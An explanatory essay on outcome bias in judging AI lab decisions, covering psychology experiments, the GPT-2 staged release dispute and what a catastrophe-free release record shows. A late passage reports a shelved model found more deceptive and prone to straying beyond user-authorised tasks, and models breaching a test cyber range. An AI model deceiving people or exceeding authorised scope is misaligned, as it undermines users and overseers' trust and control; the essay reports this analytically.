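# Outcome bias in judging AI lab strategy and safety decisions

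## What outcome bias is, and when a result is evidence about a decision

Outcome bias is the habit of rating a decision as better or worse because of its result, when the result adds nothing to what the judge already knows about how the decision was made. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly by asking people to rate the decisions of doctors and gamblers, and economists have since looked for it among sports coaches. AI companies make large decisions under heavy uncertainty, and outsiders often judge those decisions later, knowing the results. They might conclude that OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its language model GPT-2 looks too cautious because no great harm followed, that past releases look safe because no AI catastrophe has happened, or that a lab's early funders look foolish because the lab turned out badly. Each argument infers the quality of a decision from its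 result, and whether that inference is sound depends on what else the judge knows.

Suppose a man drives home drunk and arrives unharmed. A friend who concludes that driving was a reasonable choice shows outcome bias, which is letting the result of a decision distort the judgment of its quality. A friend who says the man was obviously going to make it shows hindsight bias, which is overestimating, once the result is known, how likely it looked beforehand. People can show either bias without the other. Someone might put the risk of a crash at one in fifty both before and after the trip, and still think better of the driver because nobody got hurt. The example comes from *Thinking in Bets* (Duke, 2018), a book on decisions by a former poker professional, which uses it to show that no sober person would think driving drunk was a good decision just because the driver got home safely, although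 people do make this mistake with less familiar gambles.

Poker players call outcome bias "resulting", a word that Duke popularised. Duke's main example comes from American football. In the closing seconds of the 2015 Super Bowl, the Seattle coach, Pete Carroll, called a pass from one yard out when everyone expected a run. The pass was intercepted, Seattle lost, and the press called it the worst call in the game's history. Over the previous fifteen seasons, defenders had intercepted about 2% of passes from that spot. Duke concludes that Carroll made a good decision and got a bad result. The 2% figure doesn't quite establish that, because defending the pass also requires the odds on a run, but the critics mostly weren't arguing about odds.

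Decision analysts call a judgment ex ante if it uses only what the decision-maker could have known before the result, and ex post if it also uses the result. Hindsight bias makes it hard to judge a decision ex ante once the result is known. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found that telling people how a historical episode ended raised the probability they assigned to that ending, even when they tried to answer as if they did not know it.

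The two biases can also affect the same judgment independently. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, asked 282 people in Britain and Germany about the decision to give London the 2012 Games. Respondents rated the decision more highly if they thought the Games had gone well and, separately, if they thought a good Games had been foreseeable. The data are correlational, so some respondents may have enjoyed the Games more because they had liked the choice of London from the start.

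### What the experiments found

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), the founding study, reports five experiments with American students. Their design is based on the idea that if a judge knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, the result provides no further evidence about the decision, so any effect it has on the judge's rating of the decision is bias.

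In the first experiment, 20 students read 15 short medical cases. One case describes a 55-year-old man whose chest pain has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another. The students rated "the decision itself, the quality of thinking that went into it", from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) down to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. This gap probably understates the effect, because every student saw both versions and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

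Baron and Hershey then asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successes higher.

The third experiment used monetary gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, to address the possibility that students had doubted the medical numbers they were given and taken a death as a sign that the physician had missed something. A man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, students rated his choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

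The same experiment shows that people can rate a cautious person lower because the danger did not materialise. When the man took the safe $200, students rated him 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had he gambled, affected their ratings even though he could not have known it.

Baron and Hershey tested one explanation for the bias, that a result draws attention to the arguments it supports. For example, a death on the operating table would make the risk of death seem more important. In the second experiment, this held for physicians' surgical decisions but not for patients' decisions or choices about medical tests, so it explains at most part of the bias. In the fourth experiment, the bias also affected judgments of the person, as students expected physicians whose decisions had ended badly to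 be less competent in future, even though the instructions stated that someone else performed the procedure.

The fifth experiment is the most telling because the better decision-maker lost. Each of 111 students imagined a partner drawing cards on behalf of both, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition, the partner drew from the unknown deck, lost, and switched to the ordinary deck. This was sensible, since a black card is some reason to think the unknown deck has fewer red cards. In another, the partner drew from the unknown deck, won, and switched anyway, even though a red card is some reason to stay with that deck. In both conditions, the second draw had the same result as the first. Of the 29 students whose partner won, 13 became more willing to let that partner choose for them again and one became less willing.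 Of the 29 whose partner lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Twenty students is a small sample for such a widely cited finding. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 online participants, after publicly registering their hypotheses and exclusion rules. They used only the bypass case and showed each participant one result (a between-subject design) instead of both (a within-subject design). This is closer to real life, where someone judging a decision sees only one outcome.

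The replication found a larger bias than the 1988 experiment. Participants gave decisions that ended well an average rating of 1.78 and those that ended badly 0.68. In standard deviations (Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size), the gap was 0.77 when the patient had decided and 1.10 when the physician had. The corresponding figures for the 1988 experiment were 0.21 and 0.53, though the change of design makes a direct comparison unreliable. Participants in the replication also had to say whether the operation had succeeded before they rated anything, which may have drawn their attention to the result.

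Aiyer and colleagues added three measures. Participants held the decision-maker more responsible after a success than after a failure, and were readier to say that most people would have chosen the same way. On the third measure, most participants said that the result should count in judging the decision, with averages above 4 on a five-point scale, which complicates Baron and Hershey's 1988 account. The 44 who said it should not count still rated successes higher (d = 0.64). This supports Baron and Hershey's claim that people judge decisions by their results even when they believe they shouldn't, but the group is small. Most of the sample seem to hold a mistaken belief that a good result makes a good decision, even when they have been told the 8% figure.

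### Coaches and narrow losses

Outcome bias also appears outside experiments, among people whose jobs depend on their decisions. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional basketball coaches revise their strategy more often after a loss than after a win, even when the margin is tiny. Price reports in *The Blame Game*, an article for Behavioral Scientist, that the difference was 17 percent for changes to the starting line-up, based on more than 20,000 games. Teams that win by one point and teams that lose by one have nearly identical records in the five games before and after, so a narrow loss gives coaches almost no new information. Coaches even responded to the accuracy of the other team's free throws, which they cannot control.

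The size of the jump is less certain than its existence. BYU's own news release, *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, reports that coaches changed the line-up a quarter of the time after narrow wins and a third of the time after narrow losses, a relative increase well above 17 percent. It also reports an estimate that this pattern leads to about one extra loss per team per season.

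A 2011 working paper by Lefgren and colleagues, on football coaches, sets out the error in mathematical form. A coach is unsure whether the current game plan suits the team. A rational coach starts with some odds that it does and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed score is if the plan is right than if it is wrong. The score margin contains all the information there is. A biased coach then multiplies the odds again, by some factor k greater than one, for having won, or divides them by k for having lost:

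*odds after a win = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the score × k*

There is no bias when k equals one, but when k is greater than one, belief in the plan jumps at the line between winning and losing. The researchers found such a jump in coaches' behavior.

Later work suggests that the bias extends beyond one league. *Replication: Do coaches stick with what barely worked?* (Meier, Flepp and Franck, 2023) found it again in men's professional basketball, and also in women's professional basketball, college basketball and professional football, though in some cases it has weakened over time. *Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak* (Yashiki, 2025) examined baseballs that came down within 20 feet of the outfield wall, where a little luck separates a home run from an out. Players who got the home run were about five percentage points more likely to start the next game. More experienced managers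 showed less of the bias, so people may be able to partly unlearn it.

### When a result is fair evidence

All of these studies create or find situations in which the result adds no information about the quality of the decision. But outsiders judging a company rarely know what its decision-makers knew, so the result can be evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that a judge with nothing else to go on can reasonably suspect, at first, that a space-shuttle accident came from a bad decision. Lefgren and colleagues give the example of a buyer who finds a massive mould problem soon after closing on a house and reasonably suspects that the seller knew. Baron and Hershey add that results deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their judges about what they knew. This description fits AI companies fairly well, because they have commercial reasons to describe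 their own safety work favourably.

People can also use results to improve their next decision of the same type. Someone who draws red cards from an unknown deck learns about the deck and should bet differently afterwards, but that doesn't make the first bet any wiser. Blame is a separate matter from quality of judgment. Baron and Hershey accept that it generally makes sense to punish worse consequences more severely, because severity is some evidence of negligence.

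How strong a clue is a result, then? Take a lab that is equally likely, as far as an outsider can tell, to be careful or careless. Suppose that a release by a careful lab has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a release by a careless lab 5%. The lab releases one model. Bayes' rule gives the outsider's new belief:

| Result of the release | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the lab is careful |
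|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 50% → 51% |
| Harm | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 50% → 17% |

The 51% is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95), and the 17% is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05). Harm is strong evidence of carelessness, while its absence is close to no evidence of care, because careless labs also get away with it 95% of the time. (A long run of harmless releases is a different calculation.)

A harmful release is stronger evidence about a lab's care than a harmless one because harm is rare. If careful labs caused harm 40% of the time and careless ones 80%, a harmless release would raise the probability that a lab is careful from 50% to 75%, and a harmful one would lower it only to 33%. So anyone who treats a harmless release as proof of good judgment is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a bad decision would very probably have caused harm.

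Even with the strong clue, a 17% chance that the lab was careful means that about one harmful release in six comes from a careful lab that was unlucky, and a critic who condemns on the result alone will wrong that lab. The result should also count for less when the judge knows more about the process. An auditor who has inspected the lab and is 99% sure that it is careful should lower that estimate only to about 95% after a harmful release. In the studies of outcome bias, the judge knows the whole process, so the result should not change the judgment at all.

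An ex ante judgment evaluates the decision process directly, which requires establishing what the decision-maker knew or could have found out, what the other options were, how probable each result of each option looked at the time, and what was at stake. The case description gives all of this for the bypass patient. If the operation gives survivors 15 more years and he can expect ten without it, then a 92% chance of survival makes its expected value (the possible results, each weighted by its probability) 13.8 years against ten, before counting the relief from pain. On those numbers, the physician's decision is defensible even if the man dies.

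Critics of an AI lab are not given a figure like the 8%. They have to reconstruct it, preferably from tests, forecasts and internal memos that predate the result, because estimates made afterwards drift towards whatever happened. The same assessment should cover whether the lab ought to have gathered more information before acting. Baron and Hershey point out that arguments of this kind are equally true whether the result was good or bad. If a lab skipped a test it should have run before a release, that was a mistake at the time, even if nothing went wrong afterwards.

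## Was OpenAI overcautious with GPT-2?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can then continue any text a user gives it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version until November because it feared misuse. In the meantime it published smaller versions one after another, which AI developers call staged release. No great harm followed. Critics still cite the episode as a false alarm, and in 2025 OpenAI described its own caution as "outsized". Whether the caution was excessive depends on what OpenAI could have known in 2019, much of which it published at the time.

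### Nine months of staged release

The versions differ in their number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. The larger versions wrote more coherent text.

| Date in 2019 | Version published | What OpenAI did or reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with selected partners |
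| August | 774 million | Reported that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Reported no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, but thought withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. It called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In an update that May, OpenAI described its plan to release larger versions in stages.

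By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6 month follow up*, four research organisations were studying the model. Cornell University was studying whether it could fool readers, the Middlebury Institute how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin how easily software could detect its output. In Cornell's research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped choose which samples the readers saw. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. It also warned that misuse of the August version could change its plan to publish the full model.

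OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports the last round of findings. Readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda by doing so themselves for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of misuse. Its full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), adds that learning about beneficial uses also made OpenAI more confident about publishing.

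The lack of observed misuse was weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and the company thought a working system might need 99.9% accuracy or better. Anyone using GPT-2 discreetly to write spam had a good chance of going unnoticed. OpenAI conceded it could not be aware of every threat.

### Objections made before the result

Critics objected within days of the announcement, before anyone could know how the release would turn out, so outcome bias can't explain their objections. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) made the most careful case for publishing. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, estimated that ten rented servers could train a copy in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. On that estimate, withholding the model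 would delay copies by a couple of months.

Howard thought that the most dangerous users, such as a foreign government trying to swing an election, could easily pay $100,000, while small organisations could not. He also thought defenders needed the model, because the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify and counter it. He was sure that people would use GPT-2 maliciously, but still saw a case for publishing it because the delay might hinder defenders more than attackers.

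But Howard also saw value in the delay, and ended the essay undecided. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details, and Howard did not want AI researchers to adopt a looser norm.

The AI magazine The Gradient published an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, the letter argued that the model's importance outweighed the risks. The magazine also published an article taking the opposite view, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. It answers the comparison with Photoshop, which also made fakery easier, by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

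Other critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes a research community split between those who saw a smart precaution and those who saw a publicity stunt. The suspicion was reasonable, because OpenAI had given a few news outlets access to a demonstration while keeping the model from most researchers. If the charge is true, OpenAI's statements about the danger deserve less weight. The delay could still have been right, since a company can benefit from a warning that is also correct.

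### OpenAI's later verdict and Brundage's reply

Journalists began joking about the warning on the day of the full release, when The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). They could judge the warning only by OpenAI's change of mind, because the full release had not yet had any results.

OpenAI assessed its own approach to GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. The company wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive tasks a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, all a lab can do is practise for the jump, by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI wrote that it had done this with GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress and prefers iterative deployment, releasing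 successive systems and learning from each.

The first version of that passage was probably harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes it with the phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, also quoted "disproportionate" in his reply. By 7 March, when Nolan reported on the dispute, the passage said "outsized", so OpenAI seems to have changed it within a week. The change matters a little because outsized caution may be justified if the stakes are high enough, whereas disproportionate caution is by definition too much.

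Brundage's reply, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI 106 not so fast*, praised most of OpenAI's document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. Brundage made these points:

- The release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and many security experts thanked it for its caution.
- No part of the decision depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.
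- OpenAI offered no evidence that the caution was disproportionate ex ante. "Ex post, it probably would have been OK" to publish at once, but that doesn't make it responsible given the information at the time.
- Nothing in the 2019 announcement was alarmist. Everything it described as a plausible outcome of language models, good or bad, came true, though later than some people had feared.
- The new account seemed to treat concerns as alarmist and to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone slows down. Brundage called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI, and questioned what OpenAI hoped to achieve by belittling caution.

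The third point is the important one, and it is correct. In its 2019 posts, OpenAI justified the delay by the risk of misuse and never mentioned a sudden jump to AGI, which supports the second point. But OpenAI's later account is right that practice was part of the motive. When OpenAI published the full model in November, other developers had already released larger ones, and OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

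The fourth point is weaker because here Brundage too relies on later results. People have misused later, more capable models, which vindicates a general warning about language models but doesn't show that publishing GPT-2 in February 2019 would have been dangerous.

Mowshowitz defends the delay, writing that "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight". Nobody knew what would happen if a model that much more capable than earlier ones were released, and OpenAI could not recall it once people had downloaded it. Releasing a small version first let the company watch what happened while it could still withhold the larger ones.

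### When waiting is worth its cost

The harmless result fits two explanations. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or it may have been somewhat dangerous and the delay helped by giving people time to prepare. Suppose an observer finds these equally likely, and that "somewhat dangerous" means a 5% chance of serious harm from immediate release, which a delay would cut to 2.5%. The chance of seeing no serious harm is then 100% under the first explanation and 97.5% under the second, so a harmless result should raise the observer's belief that GPT-2 was never dangerous from 50% to about 51%.

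If "somewhat dangerous" had instead meant an 80% chance of harm, the observer should lower that estimate to about 63%. The years since 2019 count against confident predictions that GPT-2 would do serious damage, but barely against the view that a small chance of serious damage justified a short wait. OpenAI's hesitant announcement reads more like the second view.

A simple rule shows what the decision depended on. Let *p* be the chance that immediate release causes serious harm, *r* the share of that harm a delay would avert, *H* the size of the harm, and *D* the cost of the delay, measured in the same units as *H*. Waiting has the higher expected value when

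*p × r × H > D*

Take a delay that costs 1 and a harm that costs 100:

| Chance of harm (*p*) | Share averted (*r*) | Expected harm averted | Is waiting right? | Cases in 100 where immediate release does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes | 95 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 99 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | No | 95 |

In the first row, a lab that always waits loses 100 units over 100 such decisions and averts 250 units of harm. Waiting is the right policy, yet in 95 of the 100 cases a critic can correctly say that releasing without waiting would have done no harm. In the second row, the lab loses 100 units to avert 50, and the critic is right to call it overcautious. But the results look almost the same in both rows, so the critic can't tell from one harmless release which row the lab was in.

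The dispute is therefore about how *p*, *r*, *H* and *D* looked in 2019. Howard's argument fits the third row, where the danger is real but the delay doesn't stop the people who would cause harm. OpenAI's May update lists considerations that largely overlap with these quantities, including how easily people could use each version, how soon others would replicate it, and how much demand there was for good uses. None of OpenAI's three posts on the release puts a number on any of them, which makes the decision harder both to defend and to criticize.

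Later experience can improve these estimates for the next decision. On *p* and *H*, it mostly suggests that OpenAI feared the wrong things, or feared them too early. After two years of selling access to GPT-3 and other successors, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Disinformation had been a central fear in 2019, though the change is a company's policy choice and not a measurement of harm.

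Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, reached a similar conclusion. In a 2024 retrospective that Simon Willison discusses, Clark warns that the timing, scale and severity of misuse are hard to predict, which is a problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now. *GPT2 five years on* includes a longer extract, in which Clark still stands by a 2019 recommendation that governments monitor what AI systems can do. Better monitoring would give the next lab a more reliable estimate of *p* than OpenAI had.

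The evidence on *r* is mixed. The groups that replicated GPT-2 mostly held back as well. The company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged release, and *The hacker learns to trust* discusses an independent replicator who decided against publishing. This restraint made the delay more effective than Howard's cost estimate implied, but OpenAI could not count on it in February. In 2022, however, the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the model itself, and somebody leaked the model after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

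On *D*, the smaller versions seem to have provided part of the full model's benefit. By July 2019 programmers had built a code-completion tool and a public writing website on GPT-2. But researchers lacked the full model for nine months, and small organisations could not afford to train their own.

The answer may also differ by stage. Waiting looks defensible in February, when the model was new, a delay had few downsides, and OpenAI had a plausible reason to think that a few months would help. By November others had published larger models, so the delay could prevent little harm, and the case for the last few weeks or months of waiting depended mainly on its value as a test case. A critic could have objected on those grounds at the time, before knowing whether any harm followed.

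### GPT-2 as a precedent in 2026

A false alarm, or a warning that people remember as one, makes later warnings less credible. This harm from caution belongs in *D*, and the GPT-2 warning is still causing it. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. On 8 April, surprisetalk (2026), a user of a programmers' forum, reposted a 2019 article headlined *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. The first commenter wanted a compilation of such moments from OpenAI and complained of years of overhyping. AInauten's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* summarises an op-ed by John Thickstun that also goes back to GPT-2 and argues that investors take OpenAI's statements about the dangers of AI as a sign of how powerful it is.

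GPT-2 has little bearing on whether Mythos Preview could break into computer networks. A company's record of warnings is fair evidence about how far to trust its next one, but GPT-2 is one case from a different company, and the feared harm was fake text. Testers can also measure a model's ability to break into networks directly. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat a small, weakly defended practice network run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. By December, the institute had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models broke into a much better protected network in every completed run.

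Nobody was actively defending that network, and a setup error had given the models extra access, so the tests don't measure how likely a damaging attack is in the real world. Results from December also can't show that Anthropic decided well in April, but they do show that the ability it was worried about was real and growing. OpenAI could not demonstrate as much about GPT-2 in February 2019.

Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. No one will be able to judge that decision by what happened after an October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive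 and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

The publicity charge fits this case less well, since admitting that a model deceives people is poor advertising. The delay was also fairly short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The successor's record can't show what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, because it is a different model, released under standards that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. If the successor does no harm, somebody will probably still conclude that GPT-6.1 Astra would have been fine too. The decision should instead be judged by how well the tests behind those standards predict harmful behaviour, and how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell below the standard.

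## What the absence of a catastrophe shows about past AI releases

GPT-2's harmless release is weak evidence partly because it is a single case. AI companies have since released dozens of stronger models, many despite warnings, and none has caused a catastrophe. People who think the warnings were wrong can now cite this long record, and they add that experience is a better guide than theory.

### The case from experience

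OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 corrected some of its expectations about misuse. When it began selling access to the model in 2020, it was especially worried about political disinformation and capped the length of the model's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. It also caught hundreds of users attempting kinds of misuse that had not featured prominently in its forecasts, such as spam for dubious medical products.

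OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety makes a general policy of releasing successive systems. OpenAI says this shows it how people really use and misuse them and gives society time to adapt, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Even sceptics of the company can agree that laboratory tests miss a lot. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in testing but then missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

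Other writers go further and conclude that the warnings were wrong. Rohit Krishnan, in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, points out that developers have passed the supposed danger threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. Krishnan adds that Chinese companies released powerful models, many with very limited safety training, and no "worldwide Pentagon hacks" followed. In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt says of earlier proposals to limit models, "It was ridiculous back then; it looks more ridiculous now." One campaign wanted to prohibit models more capable than GPT-3, and the Center for AI Safety proposed banning open-source models above 10^23 FLOPs, which would have covered Meta's Llama 2.

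In that verdict, "ridiculous back then" is a judgment based on what was known at the time, while "more ridiculous now" relies on what happened afterwards. Weiss-Blatt says that all the proposals predicted doom above their thresholds, but one on the list, from the consultancy Gladstone AI, would have treated such models as "dangerous until proven safe". That is a rule about who has to supply the evidence, so a harmless release doesn't refute it.

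Krishnan's better complaint, which Techdirt also quotes, is that the proposed limit is "always just a bit higher than where we are today". Nobody can test a warning if its limit rises with each release. Forecasters could fix this by saying in advance which abilities they consider dangerous, and how dangerous.

### How much a clean record can show

Critics and defenders of past AI releases agree that none has caused a catastrophe. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that AI companies are taking morally impermissible risks, but he agrees that no model so far has caused a society-scale disaster. This record doesn't by itself show that releasing the models was a safe decision, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe was when the companies decided. A clean record is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous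 policy would have produced a different one.

Suppose each release independently carries the same unknown chance *p* of catastrophe. The chance that *n* releases all go well is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that the record leaves open, statisticians usually look for the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

For 20 releases, this shortcut gives an upper limit of 15%, and the exact limit is 14%. So 20 releases without a catastrophe cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a chance of catastrophe of about one in seven per release. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 releases without a catastrophe, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

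The 14% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and few people think past releases were that dangerous. A 2% risk per release is a more realistic test. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has named 2% as the chance of extinction worth accepting from AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns that the risks would soon add up if companies accepted 2% for every model. At that rate, the world has a 67% chance of getting through 20 releases without a catastrophe, but a slightly less than even chance of getting through 35. A clean record after 20 releases is therefore the more likely result even under a policy that started with a slightly more than even chance of causing a catastrophe by the 35th.

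The comparison of a careful lab with a careless one leads to a similar answer. One harmless release barely moved an outsider's belief that the lab was careful, from 50% to 51%. Twenty move it to about 70%, if the chances of harm are 1% and 5% as before. Other chances give very different results:

| Chance of harm per release (careful lab, careless lab) | Chance of 20 harmless releases (careful lab, careless lab) | Belief that the lab is careful, starting from 50% |
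|---|---|---|
| 1%, 20% | 82%, 1% | 99% |
| 1%, 5% | 82%, 36% | 70% |
| 0.1%, 1% | 98%, 82% | 55% |
| 0.01%, 0.1% | 99.8%, 98% | 50.5% |

Krishnan and Weiss-Blatt have a strong case against anyone who thought that each release carried a 20% risk. But the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence about whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and that difference matters a great deal when the possible harm is catastrophic. Häggström is wary of resting a case on tiny probabilities, but calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

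Whatever unit we count, the upper limit allows for about three catastrophes in a future period with as much use as the past one. A defender of the labs might object to using 20, because people have had billions of conversations with these models. If any conversation could start a catastrophe, a billion harmless ones would put the upper limit at three in a billion. That rate is much lower, but it applies to the billions of conversations people will have in the future.

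Twenty releases may also provide less evidence than 20 independent trials. Several might be small revisions of one model that share its faults. And a model that came out last month has had only a month to cause harm. If its developer lets anyone download it, people can go on modifying and misusing it for years.

### Whether the next system resembles the last

All these calculations assume that the next release is like the earlier ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often and changes little each time. Trager doubted that OpenAI could do this, because some of its new systems might differ significantly from earlier ones. OpenAI partly concedes this in its 2025 statement, which describes insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive"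 for future ones.

Self-driving car developers used a cautious version of the approach OpenAI proposes. They put cars on the road, collected data, improved the cars and repeated the process. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, this took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round. AI companies move faster, as the jump in their models' hacking ability between April and December 2026 shows.

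OpenAI replies that progress is continuous, so each system is only one step beyond the last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, published an answer in a single-author series. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that a trend can be predictable without being slow, and points out that OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. The essay also rejects the idea that science requires companies to keep building and see what happens, because nobody is "obliged by scientific honor" to run an experiment that would probably kill everyone.

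The two sides dispute whether the experiment would kill everyone, so the essay doesn't show that any past release was wrong. It does identify a limit to learning from experience. A developer can learn from a failure only if there is time to correct it afterward, and there was plenty of time in the case of GPT-3's spam.

Krishnan argues that we can expect safety to continue because engineers make technology safe as they build it, since otherwise no one would use it. For example, nobody would drive a car that occasionally blew up. This argument is persuasive for harms to the customer but less so for harms to other people, since a fraudster will pay for a model that is good at fraud.

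### Near misses

A record without catastrophes can still contain near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested how people judge them. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. In the story, as described in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011), the manager is short of time and skips investigating a possible design flaw before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In the near-miss version, the flaw causes a problem and the craft survives only because of where the sun happens to be.

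Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after the failure. According to Dillon and Tinsley's summary in *Management Insights* (2008), participants also considered the near-miss manager more deserving of promotion than the one who failed, although both had made the same decisions.

In further experiments, people who had information about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that the near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering the probability of failure they stated. Surviving a danger is some evidence that it is survivable, but if people's estimates of the risk didn't fall, many of them were not reasoning from that evidence.

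Foam debris regularly struck space shuttles during ascent, and each safe return seems to have made NASA's engineers and managers less worried about it, until foam damage destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003. According to the space historian Andrew Chaikin, many people at NASA reasoned the same way before the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. They believed that a pure-oxygen cabin would not catch fire in Apollo because none had in the earlier Mercury and Gemini programmes. Those programmes made 16 crewed flights, and 16 flights without a fire are consistent with a 17% risk of fire per flight.

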